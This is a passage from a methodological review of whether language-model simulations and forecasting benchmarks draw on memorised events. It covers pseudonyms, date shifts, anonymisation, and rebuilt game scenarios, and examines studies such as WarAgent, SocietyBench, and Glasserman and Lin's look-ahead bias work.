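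The comparison can't support that conclusion, because the agents received both real names and an instruction to follow history. Agents that follow history when told to show only that they know it. A run with the real names but without the instruction would have been more informative. If GPT-4 had behaved in that run much as it did with "Country A", the pseudonyms would have made little difference, either because it wasn't recalling the war even with the real names or because it recognised the war in both versions. A run with pseudonyms and an instruction to replicate the disguised event would have shown whether the models could identify the event.

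### Changing the crisis behind the names

Hua and colleagues got better evidence from experiments on the causes of war. They again used GPT-4 but replaced the assassination with other opening events, running each one three times. When the prompt contained only the news that the day was sunny and nothing special had happened, no war broke out. A naval incident between Britain and Germany led to war in one of the three runs, and fighting between Austria-Hungary and Russia over the Dardanelles led to war in two. If the model had merely been replaying 1914, war would have broken out in every run.

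Even on the sunny day, Britain, France, Russia and Serbia formed one alliance and Germany and Austria-Hungary another in every run, and by the fifth round all eight countries had mobilised their armies without provocation. The old quarrels in the profiles or the instruction to play a war game may explain this. But the behaviour also resembles historical accounts of Europe before 1914, so the model may have recognised the setting and recalled the tension but not the war.

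Changes to the armies had less effect. Hua and colleagues cut Germany's army to about a third and tripled France's, yet Germany entered the war at about the usual time and France became no more willing to declare it. They infer that historical grievances matter more than military strength. But a model that had memorised who fought whom would have produced the same result, and the researchers would have mistaken memorised history for a finding about the causes of war. When they removed the history of the Franco-Prussian War from the profiles, however, France and Germany no longer fought each other directly, so the model was evidently using at least that part of the prompt.

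An earlier version of the audit in *The PIMMUR Principles* marks WarAgent as a simulation whose aim models could infer. It is unclear why, because the auditors fail a study if at least three of five models identify its aim, and the results for individual models appear to show that none of the five did so for WarAgent.

Even an answer marked correct would reveal little about whether the pseudonyms worked. The auditors asked the models to name the social phenomenon under study, and a model could answer "alliance formation and the outbreak of war" from the list of available moves without identifying Country A as Austria-Hungary. A model could also recognise 1914 and still describe the purpose of the study wrongly. To test the pseudonyms, the auditors would have had to ask which war it was.

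### How SocietyBench disguises an event

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) ask that question as part of their procedure for disguising recent events in *SocietyBench*, a benchmark that tests how well models forecast the course of a real controversy or conflict. It covers a harassment dispute at a university library in Wuhan, a conflict between the United States and Iran, the American law on the sale or ban of TikTok, the threat that Nasdaq would delist the server maker Super Micro, and Donald Trump's tariffs. For each event, a program builds a dated timeline from news reports and social media posts. A model reads the disguised timeline up to each of 25 cutoff dates and answers questions about what happens next.

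The first step is to make a replacement table for each event. A program replaces the longest names first, which avoids partial replacements such as "Norland-Hungary", and then repairs any text it has replaced twice. It also shifts every date in the timeline by the same random number of days, between −180 and 180, so the intervals between dates stay the same.

Three language models then read the result and try to identify the event and its date. If any of them names the specific event, the published algorithm rejects the event. If none does but at least one gets the type of event right, the program extends the replacement table, draws a new date shift, or does both, and the three models try again, for up to five rounds. If all three guess wrong, the timeline goes on to a final check, which compares it with the original by paragraph, by event and as a whole story, and repairs any damage to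 the meaning.

This is much more careful than changing "Britain" to "Country B", but it has gaps. A timeline can pass even if a model still guesses the type of event in the fifth round, and for some events the type identifies the event almost as well as its name would. For example, only one famous dispute is about a foreign-owned video app that must find a local buyer or face a ban. The consistency check comes after the models try to identify the event, so if a repair brings back a telling phrase, nobody checks for it. Wang and colleagues do not name the three models, which may be worse at recognising events than the models tested later.

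The date shift hides less than it seems to. A shift drawn evenly from −180 to 180 days moves a date by only 90 days on average, and by 30 days or less about one time in six. An event from early 2025 would stay between mid-2024 and late 2025, so a model could still match it to news from the right period. In the 1914 example, the largest shift would move the murder only to 30 December 1913 or 25 December 1914.

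Wang and colleagues write that the 180-day limit on date shifts keeps references to the seasons coherent, but a shift near the limit turns summer into winter. Many shifts would also move stock market trading to a weekend, which could let a model detect that someone has changed the dates.

They argue that knowing the real dates cannot help a model, because the correct answers use the shifted calendar. This is true of absolute dates, but a model can still use the intervals it remembers between events. If it reads of an ultimatum on 31 October and remembers that war followed five days later, it will answer 5 November, which is correct on the shifted calendar. Researchers have to keep these intervals intact, because altering them would change the crisis.

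### What the one-point difference means

Wang and colleagues tested how much the disguise mattered by restoring the real names and dates and asking the models again for the probability of particular events. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.8 earns 80 points if the event happens and 20 if it does not. The calibration score is a weighted average of these points, so a model that always answers 0.5 scores 50. With the disguise in place, the six models averaged 67. Restoring the real names and dates raised scores by only 1.0 point on average, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the models' judgement does not depend on memorised identities.

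One possible explanation is that the models had memorised little about these events, as would be expected if the events happened after their training cutoffs. Wang and colleagues don't give the dates of the events or the models' training cutoffs, but the length of each timeline shows the latest date it could have begun. The cutoff dates for the tariff questions span 2,930 days, about eight years. The benchmark appeared in August 2026, so the first cutoff date can be no later than August 2018, well within the period covered by any current model's training data. By the same reasoning, the questions about Super Micro begin no later than May 2025.

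Other events are also old enough to be in the training data of models from 2026. For example, the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025. The conflict with Iran is harder to date, since there was fighting in June 2025 and again from February 2026. So for at least some of the questions, the events that models had to "forecast" were almost certainly in their training data.

The models may instead have recognised the events despite the pseudonyms. Restoring the names would then have added no information, and the score would have barely changed even if the models relied heavily on memory. The gaps in the procedure make this possible, particularly for TikTok and the tariffs, whose timelines are the longest and offer the most clues. The models also scored higher on these two events than on the others, but a longer timeline would also help a model that forecasts without remembering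 the outcome.

The scores count against the idea that the models both recognised the events and remembered them in detail. The six models gave events that did happen an average probability of only 60 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave them only 46 per cent. A model that remembered the outcomes clearly would have been much more confident. GPT-5.5 averaged 74 per cent, so it may have remembered more, or it may be a better forecaster.

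For most of the questions, the most likely explanation seems to be that remembering the events gave the models little help, though some recognition may also have contributed. Nearly half of the questions are about whether the same thing will happen within increasingly long windows, from 7 to 90 days. A model may have memorised that the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law and still be unable to tell whether a particular announcement came in a given week. The disguised timeline contains most of the information anyone could use to answer such a question. New names likewise made little difference to the plot questions in Jiang and Ferraro's tests.

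The average may also hide a larger effect, since Wang and colleagues do not break it down by event or by model. The mean would still be 1.0 if the real names had added 5 points for one event and nothing for the other four.

One model's results suggest that a breakdown would be worthwhile. Five of the six models did better at later cutoff dates, when they were given more of the story, but Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75.1 at the earliest dates to 69.6 at the latest. Wang and colleagues call this a quirk of the model. The drop would also be expected if Gemini had memorised the older parts of the events better, since these are more likely to be in its training data.

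Researchers could make the test fairer by asking each model to identify the event after it had answered, and by reporting the effect of real names separately for events before and after the model's training cutoff. If real names improved the results only for earlier events, that would suggest the model was relying on memory. Any improvement for later events would need another explanation, since a model can use the name of a president or a company to predict their behaviour without remembering the outcome.

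The small difference in SocietyBench should not reassure someone simulating July 1914. The main question in that simulation is whether the crisis ends in war, and a model needs only the gist of the history to answer it. Real names could make very little difference to a model's accuracy on thousands of questions about what happens in a particular week and still determine whether it predicts war.

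## What is lost when names are removed

Suppose a model playing Austria-Hungary declares war in 86 per cent of runs with the real names and in 51 per cent with invented ones. Memorisation of how the crisis ended may not explain the whole 35-point drop, because the real name also lets the model draw on the facts that the empire held many restless nationalities and that its army was slow to mobilise. A minister in Vienna would have known this too, so a good simulation should use it, but the researcher may not have thought to write it into the prompt.

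A name can trigger the model's memory of the outcome, which the researcher wants to prevent. It also supplies background knowledge that people in the situation would have had. And it has social meaning, the associations people attach to it regardless of the facts, such as the sex, class or nationality a surname suggests. Pseudonymisation removes all three, and the invented name adds its own social meaning.

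*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of lost background knowledge. An annual income of $10 million would be a disaster for Apple but a triumph for a company that had never made a profit. If a program replaces the company's name and the amount, leaving "FIRM_1's annual income is NUMBER_1", nobody can tell whether the result is good or bad for the company.

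### Separating memory from background knowledge

A researcher can partly separate these effects by comparing events from before and after the model's training cutoff, the last date its training data covers. Suppose a model forecasts which side will back down in a set of trade disputes. The researcher gives it each dispute twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts, and its figures are invented.

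| | Disputes before the cutoff | Disputes after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | 82 | 68 |
| Invented names | 63 | 61 |
| Gain from real names | 19 | 7 |

The model's training data does not include the outcomes of the later disputes, so the 7 points must come from background knowledge and social meaning. If these contribute as much for the earlier disputes, memorised outcomes account for the remaining $19 - 7 = 12$ points. A researcher who looked only at the earlier disputes would have attributed all 19 points to memorisation.

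The researcher could then add a paragraph of background to the later disputes while keeping the invented names. If the score rose from 61 to 66, background knowledge would explain at least 5 of the 7 points. The other 2 could come from social meaning or from background that the paragraph left out.

The subtraction assumes that real names give the model as much background on recent disputes as on earlier ones, and that invented names stop it from recognising the earlier ones. Both assumptions often fail. The model probably has less background on recent disputes, whose main figures may have taken office after the cutoff. Deducting only 7 points then makes the estimate of memory too high. If the model recognises some of the earlier disputes despite the invented names, the score of 63 already includes some memory, and the estimate is too low.

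The comparison also requires many events with known outcomes, both before and after the training cutoff. The July Crisis happened once, long before any cutoff, and a crisis from this year would differ from it in many ways besides its date. Finance researchers can make the comparison more easily because share prices and credit ratings give them thousands of outcomes to score.

### The distraction effect

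Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, filled in all four cells for GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. Look-ahead bias is the error that arises when a model is asked to forecast from a past date but its training data includes what happened next. The researchers showed the model headlines from 2015 to 2022 and asked whether each was good or bad news for the company's share price. A simulated trader bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and closed the position at the end of the next trading period. The researchers then replaced each company's name, and any products that would identify it, such as the Xbox, with "Blahblahblah". Other meaningless strings gave similar results.

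The study used two collections, one of 129,431 headlines from the web and one of 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about large American companies. The table shows the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of one per cent).

| | Web, real names | Web, names hidden | Reuters, real names | Reuters, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 10.74 | 13.84 |
| After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 6.07 | 12.23 |

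Before the cutoff, a model with look-ahead bias should have traded better with the real names, but it traded worse in both collections. (Glasserman and Lin report a Reuters gain of 4.37 basis points from hiding names, but that is the gap between the standard deviations. The averages differ by 3.10.) They reason that knowing tomorrow's price can only help a trader, so the names must also have done harm that outweighed this help. They call this the distraction effect, in which a model's general knowledge about a company interferes with its reading of the text. For example, the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" is neither good nor bad news, but a model that has learned that Google did well in 2019 may still call it good.

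Glasserman and Lin define distraction very broadly, however. It covers every difference between the answers with and without names, except those caused by knowledge of what happened immediately after the headline. One of their examples is the news that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called this bad for Allergan when given the real names, but good when Allergan's name was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6 per cent at once, then fell 15 per cent when the deal collapsed six months later. If the answer given with real names reflected the collapse, as they suspect, the model was recalling an outcome, though one that came too late to matter to a trader who sells the next day. For someone simulating how investors reacted to the announcement, this would be memorisation. A large distraction effect is therefore not evidence that a model has memorised little.

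Applying the subtraction from the trade disputes to these returns gives opposite results for the two collections. In the web collection, real names lowered returns by 5.9 basis points before the cutoff and raised them by 5.2 after it, so the model's knowledge of the earlier period seems to have lowered returns by about 11 basis points. In the Reuters collection, real names lowered returns by 3.1 basis points before the cutoff and 6.2 after it, which suggests that such knowledge raised returns by about 3. Judging by the published test statistics, the estimate of 11 is about twice its standard error, and the estimate of 3 is smaller than its standard error. Only 314 trading days fall after the cutoff, which is too few to settle the matter.

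Hiding company names improved returns but made the model's predictions less accurate. Glasserman and Lin report that, in the web collection before the cutoff, the model correctly predicted the direction of the next price movement for 19.4 per cent of headlines with real names and 16.4 per cent with hidden ones. It was wrong on 17.6 and 39.0 per cent respectively, and made no prediction for the rest. They explain the better returns with hidden names by overconfidence. When the real name led to a wrong prediction that the model would not otherwise have made, the average loss was 242 basis points, against 97 when hiding the name did so. But the first case arose with 1.7 per cent of headlines and the second with 20.5 per cent, so the second caused the larger total loss. The simulated trader averaged headlines by company and spread its money over all the companies with news that day, so these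 per-headline figures are not directly comparable with its returns. Still, a finding that reverses when correct predictions are counted instead of money is weak evidence that names distract a model from the text. It also concerns a model from 2023, and later models may make better use of their training data about a company.

### Information loss

Wu and colleagues looked for the opposite harm, information loss, in which a model understands a text less well without the names and figures. GPT-4o mini read transcripts of earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with analysts. For each transcript, it estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's debt within a year. The main sample contains 2,488 transcripts from November 2023 to December 2024. All of them are later than the model's training cutoff, so its training data included none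 of the downgrades and any loss must come from the change in the text.

They disguised the transcripts in two ways. In one version, a program replaced every name, date and figure it found with a numbered placeholder. In the other, GPT-4o mini masked the identifying details, tested whether the company was still recognisable, and paraphrased the text if it was, for up to three rounds. GPT-4o mini could still name the company in 66.88 per cent of the transcripts with placeholders, but in only 9.04 per cent of those it had masked itself.

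With the original text, an estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a downgrade risk 6.1 percentage points higher. This fell to 4.7 points with placeholders and 4.9 with paraphrase, a loss of 20 to 23 per cent. When Wu and colleagues controlled for the estimate from the original text, the estimates from the disguised texts did not detectably improve the prediction of downgrades. Full paraphrase hid far more than placeholders but weakened the association no more, which suggests that most of the loss comes from what both methods remove.

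Numbers make up much of that. When Wu and colleagues masked everything except the numbers, the figure recovered from 4.7 to 5.8 points. Keeping only the names of people and organisations also brought it to 5.8, while keeping only the places brought it to 4.9. A researcher who replaces names but keeps the amounts may therefore lose little, although exact amounts can identify a company. A simulation of July 1914, for example, would keep the sizes of the armies, even though they are also clues to the real event.

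Wu and colleagues had the model rate ten aspects of each company's credit and quote a passage to support each rating. When the company was disguised, the model often quoted a different passage. On competitive position, for example, it kept only about a third of the original quotations. Some of these changes might also occur between two runs on the same text. But even where the model quoted the same passage, it tended to judge the company's prospects more pessimistically, and these reinterpretations account for about three fifths of the loss. A disguise can therefore bias answers as well as make them noisier. A simulated government that becomes more cautious under an invented name may be showing a bias of this kind.

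To test whether there was any memorisation for anonymisation to remove, Wu and colleagues then added transcripts from the year before the cutoff, for which later downgrades could have been in the model's training data. If memorised downgrades had influenced the model's estimates, those based on the original text should have been more accurate for that year than for the later period. They found no clear difference, and conclude that anonymisation may do more harm than good.

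The evidence on credit ratings supports the paper's conclusion, but a downgrade is an obscure event that a small model has probably read about once or twice, if at all, so the result is weak evidence about famous events. The same test failed on share prices. Predictions from the original text were significantly worse before the cutoff than after it, which look-ahead bias cannot explain. An earlier version of the paper used the share-price results as evidence that look-ahead bias mattered little. The revised version treats them as uninformative, presumably because the link between earnings calls and prices changed between the two periods.

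### The case for full paraphrase

Joseph Engelberg, Asaf Manela, William Mullins and Luka Vulicevic take a more favourable view of anonymisation. They developed entity neutering, the masking and paraphrasing procedure on which Wu and colleagues modelled their second version. A seminar abstract on the Universidad de Chile website summarises their test on more than 500,000 financial news articles. After neutering, language models identified the company no more often than chance. For articles the models could not identify, they judged the original and neutered text the same way, as good or bad news, more than 90 per cent of the time, and the two sets of judgements predicted share prices about equally well.

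These findings can be reconciled. Wu and colleagues' estimates from the original and disguised transcripts also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.907, and the loss came from the remaining differences. News articles also tend to state outright whether the news is good, whereas a downgrade forecast depends on context. When they tested 52,716 news headlines, Wu and colleagues found that hiding the names made little difference to how well the model's judgements matched share prices.

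Engelberg and his co-authors also treat the difference between the two sets of results as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. This holds if the names can only help, but distraction, if it exists, can hide part of the bias. For example, if knowing the outcome adds 5 points to a score and distraction takes away 4, hiding the names lowers the score by only 1 point, far below the true bias of 5. A small effect of anonymisation is therefore as hard to interpret as a large one.

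### Tests on ordinary benchmarks

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured the loss in performance on a wider range of tasks. They gave five models 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, both in their original form and with names and other identifying details replaced by labels such as "LOC-1". If an answer contained a label, a program replaced it with the original detail before scoring. The table shows some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

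| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini, original | GPT-4o mini, labels | Qwen2.5-72B, original | Qwen2.5-72B, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (finding answers in supplied documents) | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

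On TruthfulQA, four of the five models did better with labels. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in these questions trigger false associations, which would be a kind of distraction effect. They also conclude that more capable models depend more on names, because Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average and the much weaker Teuken-7B lost only 2.3. But Teuken scored almost nothing on two of the benchmarks, so its scores there could hardly drop. As a share of their original scores, Qwen lost about 10 per cent and Teuken about 8.

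Some of the losses occurred because a replacement tool removed information needed to answer the question. In a question about solar eclipses, it changed "Earth" and "Sun" to labels, which made the answer options indistinguishable. In a question about whether the euro had risen, it hid both exchange rates. In a medical question, it hid three of the four options, and the scoring then marked the model's choice of A as correct although the reference answer was C. The scores therefore reflect these editing errors as well as the value of names.

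A cleaner pseudonym test, in Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues (2025), *KG-LLM-Bench*, found almost no effect. Seven models answered questions about a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "France borders Spain". Each question came with 200 links about historical countries, and the model had to count links or find a path from one country to another. Replacing the countries' names with plausible invented ones changed overall accuracy by 0.2 per cent.

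Markowitz and colleagues conclude that the models did not rely heavily on memory, but they point out that memory could hardly have helped. A model may have memorised how many neighbours France has, but the 200 links include only some of them, so the memorised number would be wrong. When asked to find the country with the most links, some models seemed to do slightly better with invented names, perhaps because familiar names had led them to guess.

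The answers to RGB questions are also in the supplied text, so the collapse there needs another explanation, probably errors in the replacement. Markowitz and colleagues worked from a list of entities and could replace every one. Deußer and colleagues' tool had to find names in running text, and it detects about 91 per cent of them. An RGB question has 79 mentions of names and other details on average, so at that rate the tool would miss about seven. The question might then contain "PERSON-3" while one of the documents still had the real name. Incomplete replacement can therefore make the text harder to follow as well as leave clues to the source.

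### Names and titles of simulated people

When a model simulates people, the social meaning of a name can matter more than anything the model has memorised about it. Aher and colleagues tested this in the ultimatum game, with $10 to divide. They identified each player only by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Huang" or "Mr. Wagner", and ran 10,000 pairs of names through several models. In the largest model in this experiment, simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60 per cent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 per cent of the time. Pairs of two men behaved like pairs of two women.

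The effects were also consistent across offers. A pair of names that made acceptance more likely at $2 usually did so at $3, with correlations above 0.9 among offers from $1 to $4. Aher and colleagues note that the gap between men and women fits the "chivalry hypothesis" that men are more accepting of offers from women, but experiments with people have not reliably found such differences. The model may have learned a real tendency, a stereotype or the hypothesis itself.

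An invented name is therefore an experimental treatment, since it can change the result. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model has memorised an experiment in which Ms. Huang answers a $2 offer from Mr. Wagner, and renames them Mr. Olson and Ms. Reed. Acceptance might rise from 20 to 60 per cent only because the researcher swapped the titles, but it would look as if the new names had blocked a memorised result.

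The problem is hard to fix because a model can infer much more from a name than the player's sex. Gui and Toubia's experiment with grocery prices showed that changing one detail of a prompt can alter what the model assumes about other details, and a name could likewise suggest an age or an income. Stating the age and income would remove the ambiguity, but Gui and Toubia warn that a simulated person gives details added for this purpose more weight than a real person would.

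Horton and colleagues reply that people fill gaps in the same way. Someone who sees what wage each job applicant is asking for may infer what the job usually pays, and respond partly on that basis. On this view, the simulated experiment still measures a real effect of the prompt, though the effect may not hold in other settings. This defence is reasonable when the researcher wants to study the detail that changed. It does not help with pseudonyms, because the researcher wants the new name only to block recall.

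### Labels, invented names and shuffled real names

The choice of replacement determines which of these problems remains.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral labels, such as "Country A" | Memory, background and most social meaning | A visible sign that someone has edited the text |
| Invented names, such as "Norland" | Memory and background | Associations from the sound of the name or from a title |
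| Real names assigned at random | The link between the text and its own outcome | Memory and background of the wrong person, company or country |

Neutral labels are the safest choice where social meaning would distort the result, provided each person or place has its own label. On MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels, but 0.58 when every city became "[CITY]" and 0.52 when every name became the same blank. Deußer and colleagues also told the model that the text was anonymised, which made no difference. In simulations of people, though, a label removes information the study may need, because real people react to whom they are dealing with and "PERSON-2" gives a simulated player no information about who that is.

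Invented names read more naturally, but a single set can bias the result. "Norland" sounds northern, and a model might make the country as cautious as a Scandinavian government. A researcher can check for this by drawing several sets of names at random and repeating the simulation with each. If the rate of war varies as much between sets of invented names as it does between real and invented names, the experiment provides no evidence about memorisation.

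Shuffling real names keeps the text natural and avoids the need to invent names. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes exchanging names of the same kind between passages from different texts. In one of its examples of look-ahead bias, a model assesses Boeing's risks from the company's 2018 report using what it learned in training about the later 737 MAX scandal. After a swap, the model can no longer connect that report with Boeing, but another manufacturer's report may now carry Boeing's name and lead the model to infer a scandal that never happened there. Such errors may partly cancel out across thousands of reports, but they cannot in a simulation of one crisis. If a swap produced a prompt in which Brazil threatens Serbia, the prompt would contradict what the model has learned about both countries.

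Random assignment works better with simulated people, because a surname seldom points to one individual. Aher and colleagues combined 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups in the American census, with the titles "Mr." and "Ms.", and had each of the 1,000 resulting simulated people respond to offers from ten others. With that many names, no single one can much affect the average. An average reported alone can still mislead, since an acceptance rate of 40 per cent could come from men accepting 60 per cent of offers and women accepting 20 per cent.

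## Rephrasing the question or rebuilding the scenario

Pseudonyms leave the plot intact, and a famous plot may be enough to trigger what a model has memorised about it. A researcher can also change the wording, the setting or the rules. The ultimatum game is a useful example because a few sentences describe it completely. Suppose the original prompt is: "Another player has $10 and offers you $2. If you accept, you get $2 and the other player keeps $8. If you refuse, neither of you gets anything. Do you accept?" The table shows four degrees of change to this prompt.

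| Degree of change | The prompt after the change |
|---|---|
| New wording | A stranger has ten dollars to share and suggests giving you two of them. Say yes and you each take your part. Say no and you both go home with nothing. Which is it? |
| New cover story | A magazine will pay you and your co-author $10 for an article once you agree how to split it. Your co-author proposes $2 for you and $8 for herself. If you say no, the magazine drops the article and pays nobody. |
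| New amounts or rules | The original text, but with $730 to divide and $146 for you, or with a new rule that you get $4 if you refuse. |
| Matched new scenario | A flood will reach the field by evening. Your neighbour has the only cart and you have the only horse, and together you can save 350 sacks of grain. Your neighbour will lend the cart if you take 70 sacks and leave 280. If you refuse, the water ruins everything. |

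Rewording a question can stop verbatim recall but does little to prevent gist recall. A model that has memorised the finding that people often refuse offers of a fifth of the money can apply it to an offer of two dollars out of ten, however the researcher phrases the question.

A new cover story also removes the laboratory and the anonymous players, which are strong cues to the research on this game. If gist recall depends on those cues, it may fail too. But $10 is a common sum in that research, and the structure of a take-it-or-leave-it offer may be enough to trigger recall.

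Changing the amounts or rules of an ultimatum game can reveal recall even when it doesn't prevent it. With $730 to divide, a model can't reuse a memorised dollar figure, though it can still apply a memorised percentage. If refusing pays $4, a model that follows the textbook rule of accepting anything above zero will take a $2 offer and earn less than it would by refusing.

A matched new scenario changes the words, setting and amounts together, so it has the best chance of preventing both verbatim and gist recall. Script knowledge may affect the answers even then, because the owner of the horse still faces an unfair offer and must give something up to refuse it. A model that has learned that such situations are supposed to show people punishing unfairness can produce that result with grain as easily as with dollars. The researcher could remove the script only by removing the unfair offer,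 which would change what the study is about.

Each further change to the scenario also gives real people more reason to behave differently. For example, neighbours have to go on living next to each other, and 70 sacks of grain may feed a family through the winter.

### Games in which the remembered answer is wrong

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) applied several of these changes to five games, using twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each game had an original version, one with a new cover story, one that also shifted the numbers, and one in which the behaviour found in human studies was no longer advantageous. In the last version of the ultimatum game, two players divided 100 points, and the second received 40 for refusing the first player's offer.

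Under this rule, only offers between about 30 and 40 points distinguish a model that repeats the human pattern from one that works out the payoffs. People are usually said to start accepting at about 30 points, but accepting starts to earn more than refusing at 40. Both models refuse 20 points and accept 50. In the first design, copies of the same model made the offers, and seven of nine models never received one in the 30–40 range. Bin Tareaf therefore added a fixed schedule of nine offers from 10 to 50 points.

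By Bin Tareaf's count, only one of the twelve models, R1-Distill, put its boundary where the payoffs required. It was also the only one trained to reason at length before answering. It refused offers of up to 37 points in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. The count may be slightly too strict. Bin Tareaf treats Qwen2.5-7B as falling short because it moved its boundary from 33 to 40 points, but a model that refuses 40 points to receive 40 loses nothing.

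A model that fails to follow the payoffs may not be recalling the human result either. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of rules, even 10 points when refusing would have earned 40, which neither people nor textbooks recommend. Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 refused almost every offer in the original game. An average refusal rate under the new rule would make Qwen3-8B look as if it were following a memorised script and the other two look sensitive to the payoffs, although all three may have been ignoring the situation.

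Qwen3-32B's results are harder to interpret. It had no boundary in the original game, but under the new rule it refused offers of up to 30 points and accepted offers of 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf calls this boundary memorised because it is close to the human one, but a memorised boundary should also have appeared in the original game, where the cues were strongest. The model may instead have responded to the new reward for refusing but misestimated its size, an error that lost it only 7 and 3 points on the two offers it accepted.

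The same model shows script knowledge more clearly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. People often defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always the most profitable choice. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but still defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Three of ten models defected at the end in this way.

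A model may also recall economic theory instead of human behaviour. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), GPT-4 sometimes named the ultimatum game in its written reasoning, and the researchers thought GPT-4 had plausibly memorised the rule of accepting any offer above zero. They added a third turn, which in effect has the second player issue the ultimatum. GPT-4 did not fully extend the rational strategy to this version. Its choices also depended on the absolute amounts, which are irrelevant to that strategy.

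### New labels and new payoffs

*Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) changed the labels and the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma separately. Models played 16 rounds against copies of themselves and against simple programs. One version replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with "stag" and "hare" but kept the payoffs. These labels come from the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Another version kept the original labels but used the stag hunt's payoffs, so that a player whose partner cooperates does best by cooperating too.

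The new labels made little difference to the stronger models, but Mistral Large became less consistent and slower to adapt to its opponent. (The appendix tables for the renamed game and for the game with both changes seem to have swapped places, since two players cannot both earn 96 points with the original payoffs. Swapped back, they fit this account.)

Georgousis and colleagues consider the new payoffs more revealing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B usually earned the maximum of 96 points when playing against copies of themselves, which the researchers take as a sign that the models responded to the new incentives. But these models had already cooperated in all 16 rounds of the original game, so they could earn the maximum without changing how they played.

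The informative cases are the models that often defected in the original game and so had something to change. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 32 points in that game, which is the score for defecting throughout. With the new payoffs it averaged 68, though its results varied greatly between runs. DeepSeek R1 rose only from 36.8 to 43.8, but this is not clear evidence of a stored habit, because when both players in a stag hunt choose the safe option, neither has a reason to switch alone.

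In rock-paper-scissors, Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when rock meets paper. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the probabilities with which an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors. The expected payoffs are then

$$\text{rock: } s-3p, \qquad \text{paper: } 3r-s, \qquad \text{scissors: } p-r.$$

A player cannot be exploited if all three are zero, which happens when $r = p = \tfrac{1}{5}$ and $s = \tfrac{3}{5}$. So the best protection is to play scissors 60 per cent of the time, but many models stayed close to the familiar advice of playing each move a third of the time.

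This may be a memorised rule applied after a change made it wrong, or it may be an arithmetic error, since few people would find the answer on the spot either. According to the paper, an adaptable player would move towards the "higher-reward actions", but scissors is the only move not in the high-stakes pairing. A model that moved towards paper because it can win three points would look adaptable but be easy to beat.

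Changing the amounts can alter behaviour even if the best strategy stays the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 or 10 and called the moves "Option A" and "Option B". They report that cooperation depended on the stakes. People may also take more care over $1,000 than over $10, so a researcher who changes the amounts to block recall may also change the experiment.

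*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) replaces the famous games with new ones generated by a program. This gives a model little to recall, but because the games are new, there are no published human results for them.

### PsyAgentBench

PsyAgentBench, the set of experiments in which Bose tested the competing explanations for conformity, is mainly about matched new scenarios. Bose ran each experiment both as the textbook task and as a version with the same structure but invented content. The prompt named the experiment in half of the runs and presented the task as routine in the other half. Depending on the prompt, the model had no persona, an agreeable one ("warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly") or a sceptical one that was comfortable disagreeing with others. Bose ran each of the twelve resulting conditions with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items.

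Bose released 41,904 trials from seven experiments, two of which did not work with models. In one, on whether people return favours, the agreeable persona always complied with a request and the sceptical one almost never did, whether or not they had received a favour. The other asked participants how many people shared their opinion, but the "people" were copies of the same model, whose answers matched far more often than those of a human sample would.

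In the Asch experiment, five scripted participants wrote the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model answered. The textbook version described the lengths of lines in words, and the new version used strings of symbols. When the prompt did not name the experiment, all three models gave the group's wrong answer in less than 1 per cent of trials. The table shows the percentages when the prompt named it.

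| Model | Lines, no persona | Symbols, no persona | Lines, agreeable | Symbols, agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 46.2 | 3.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.3 | 39.2 | 96.7 | 85.8 |

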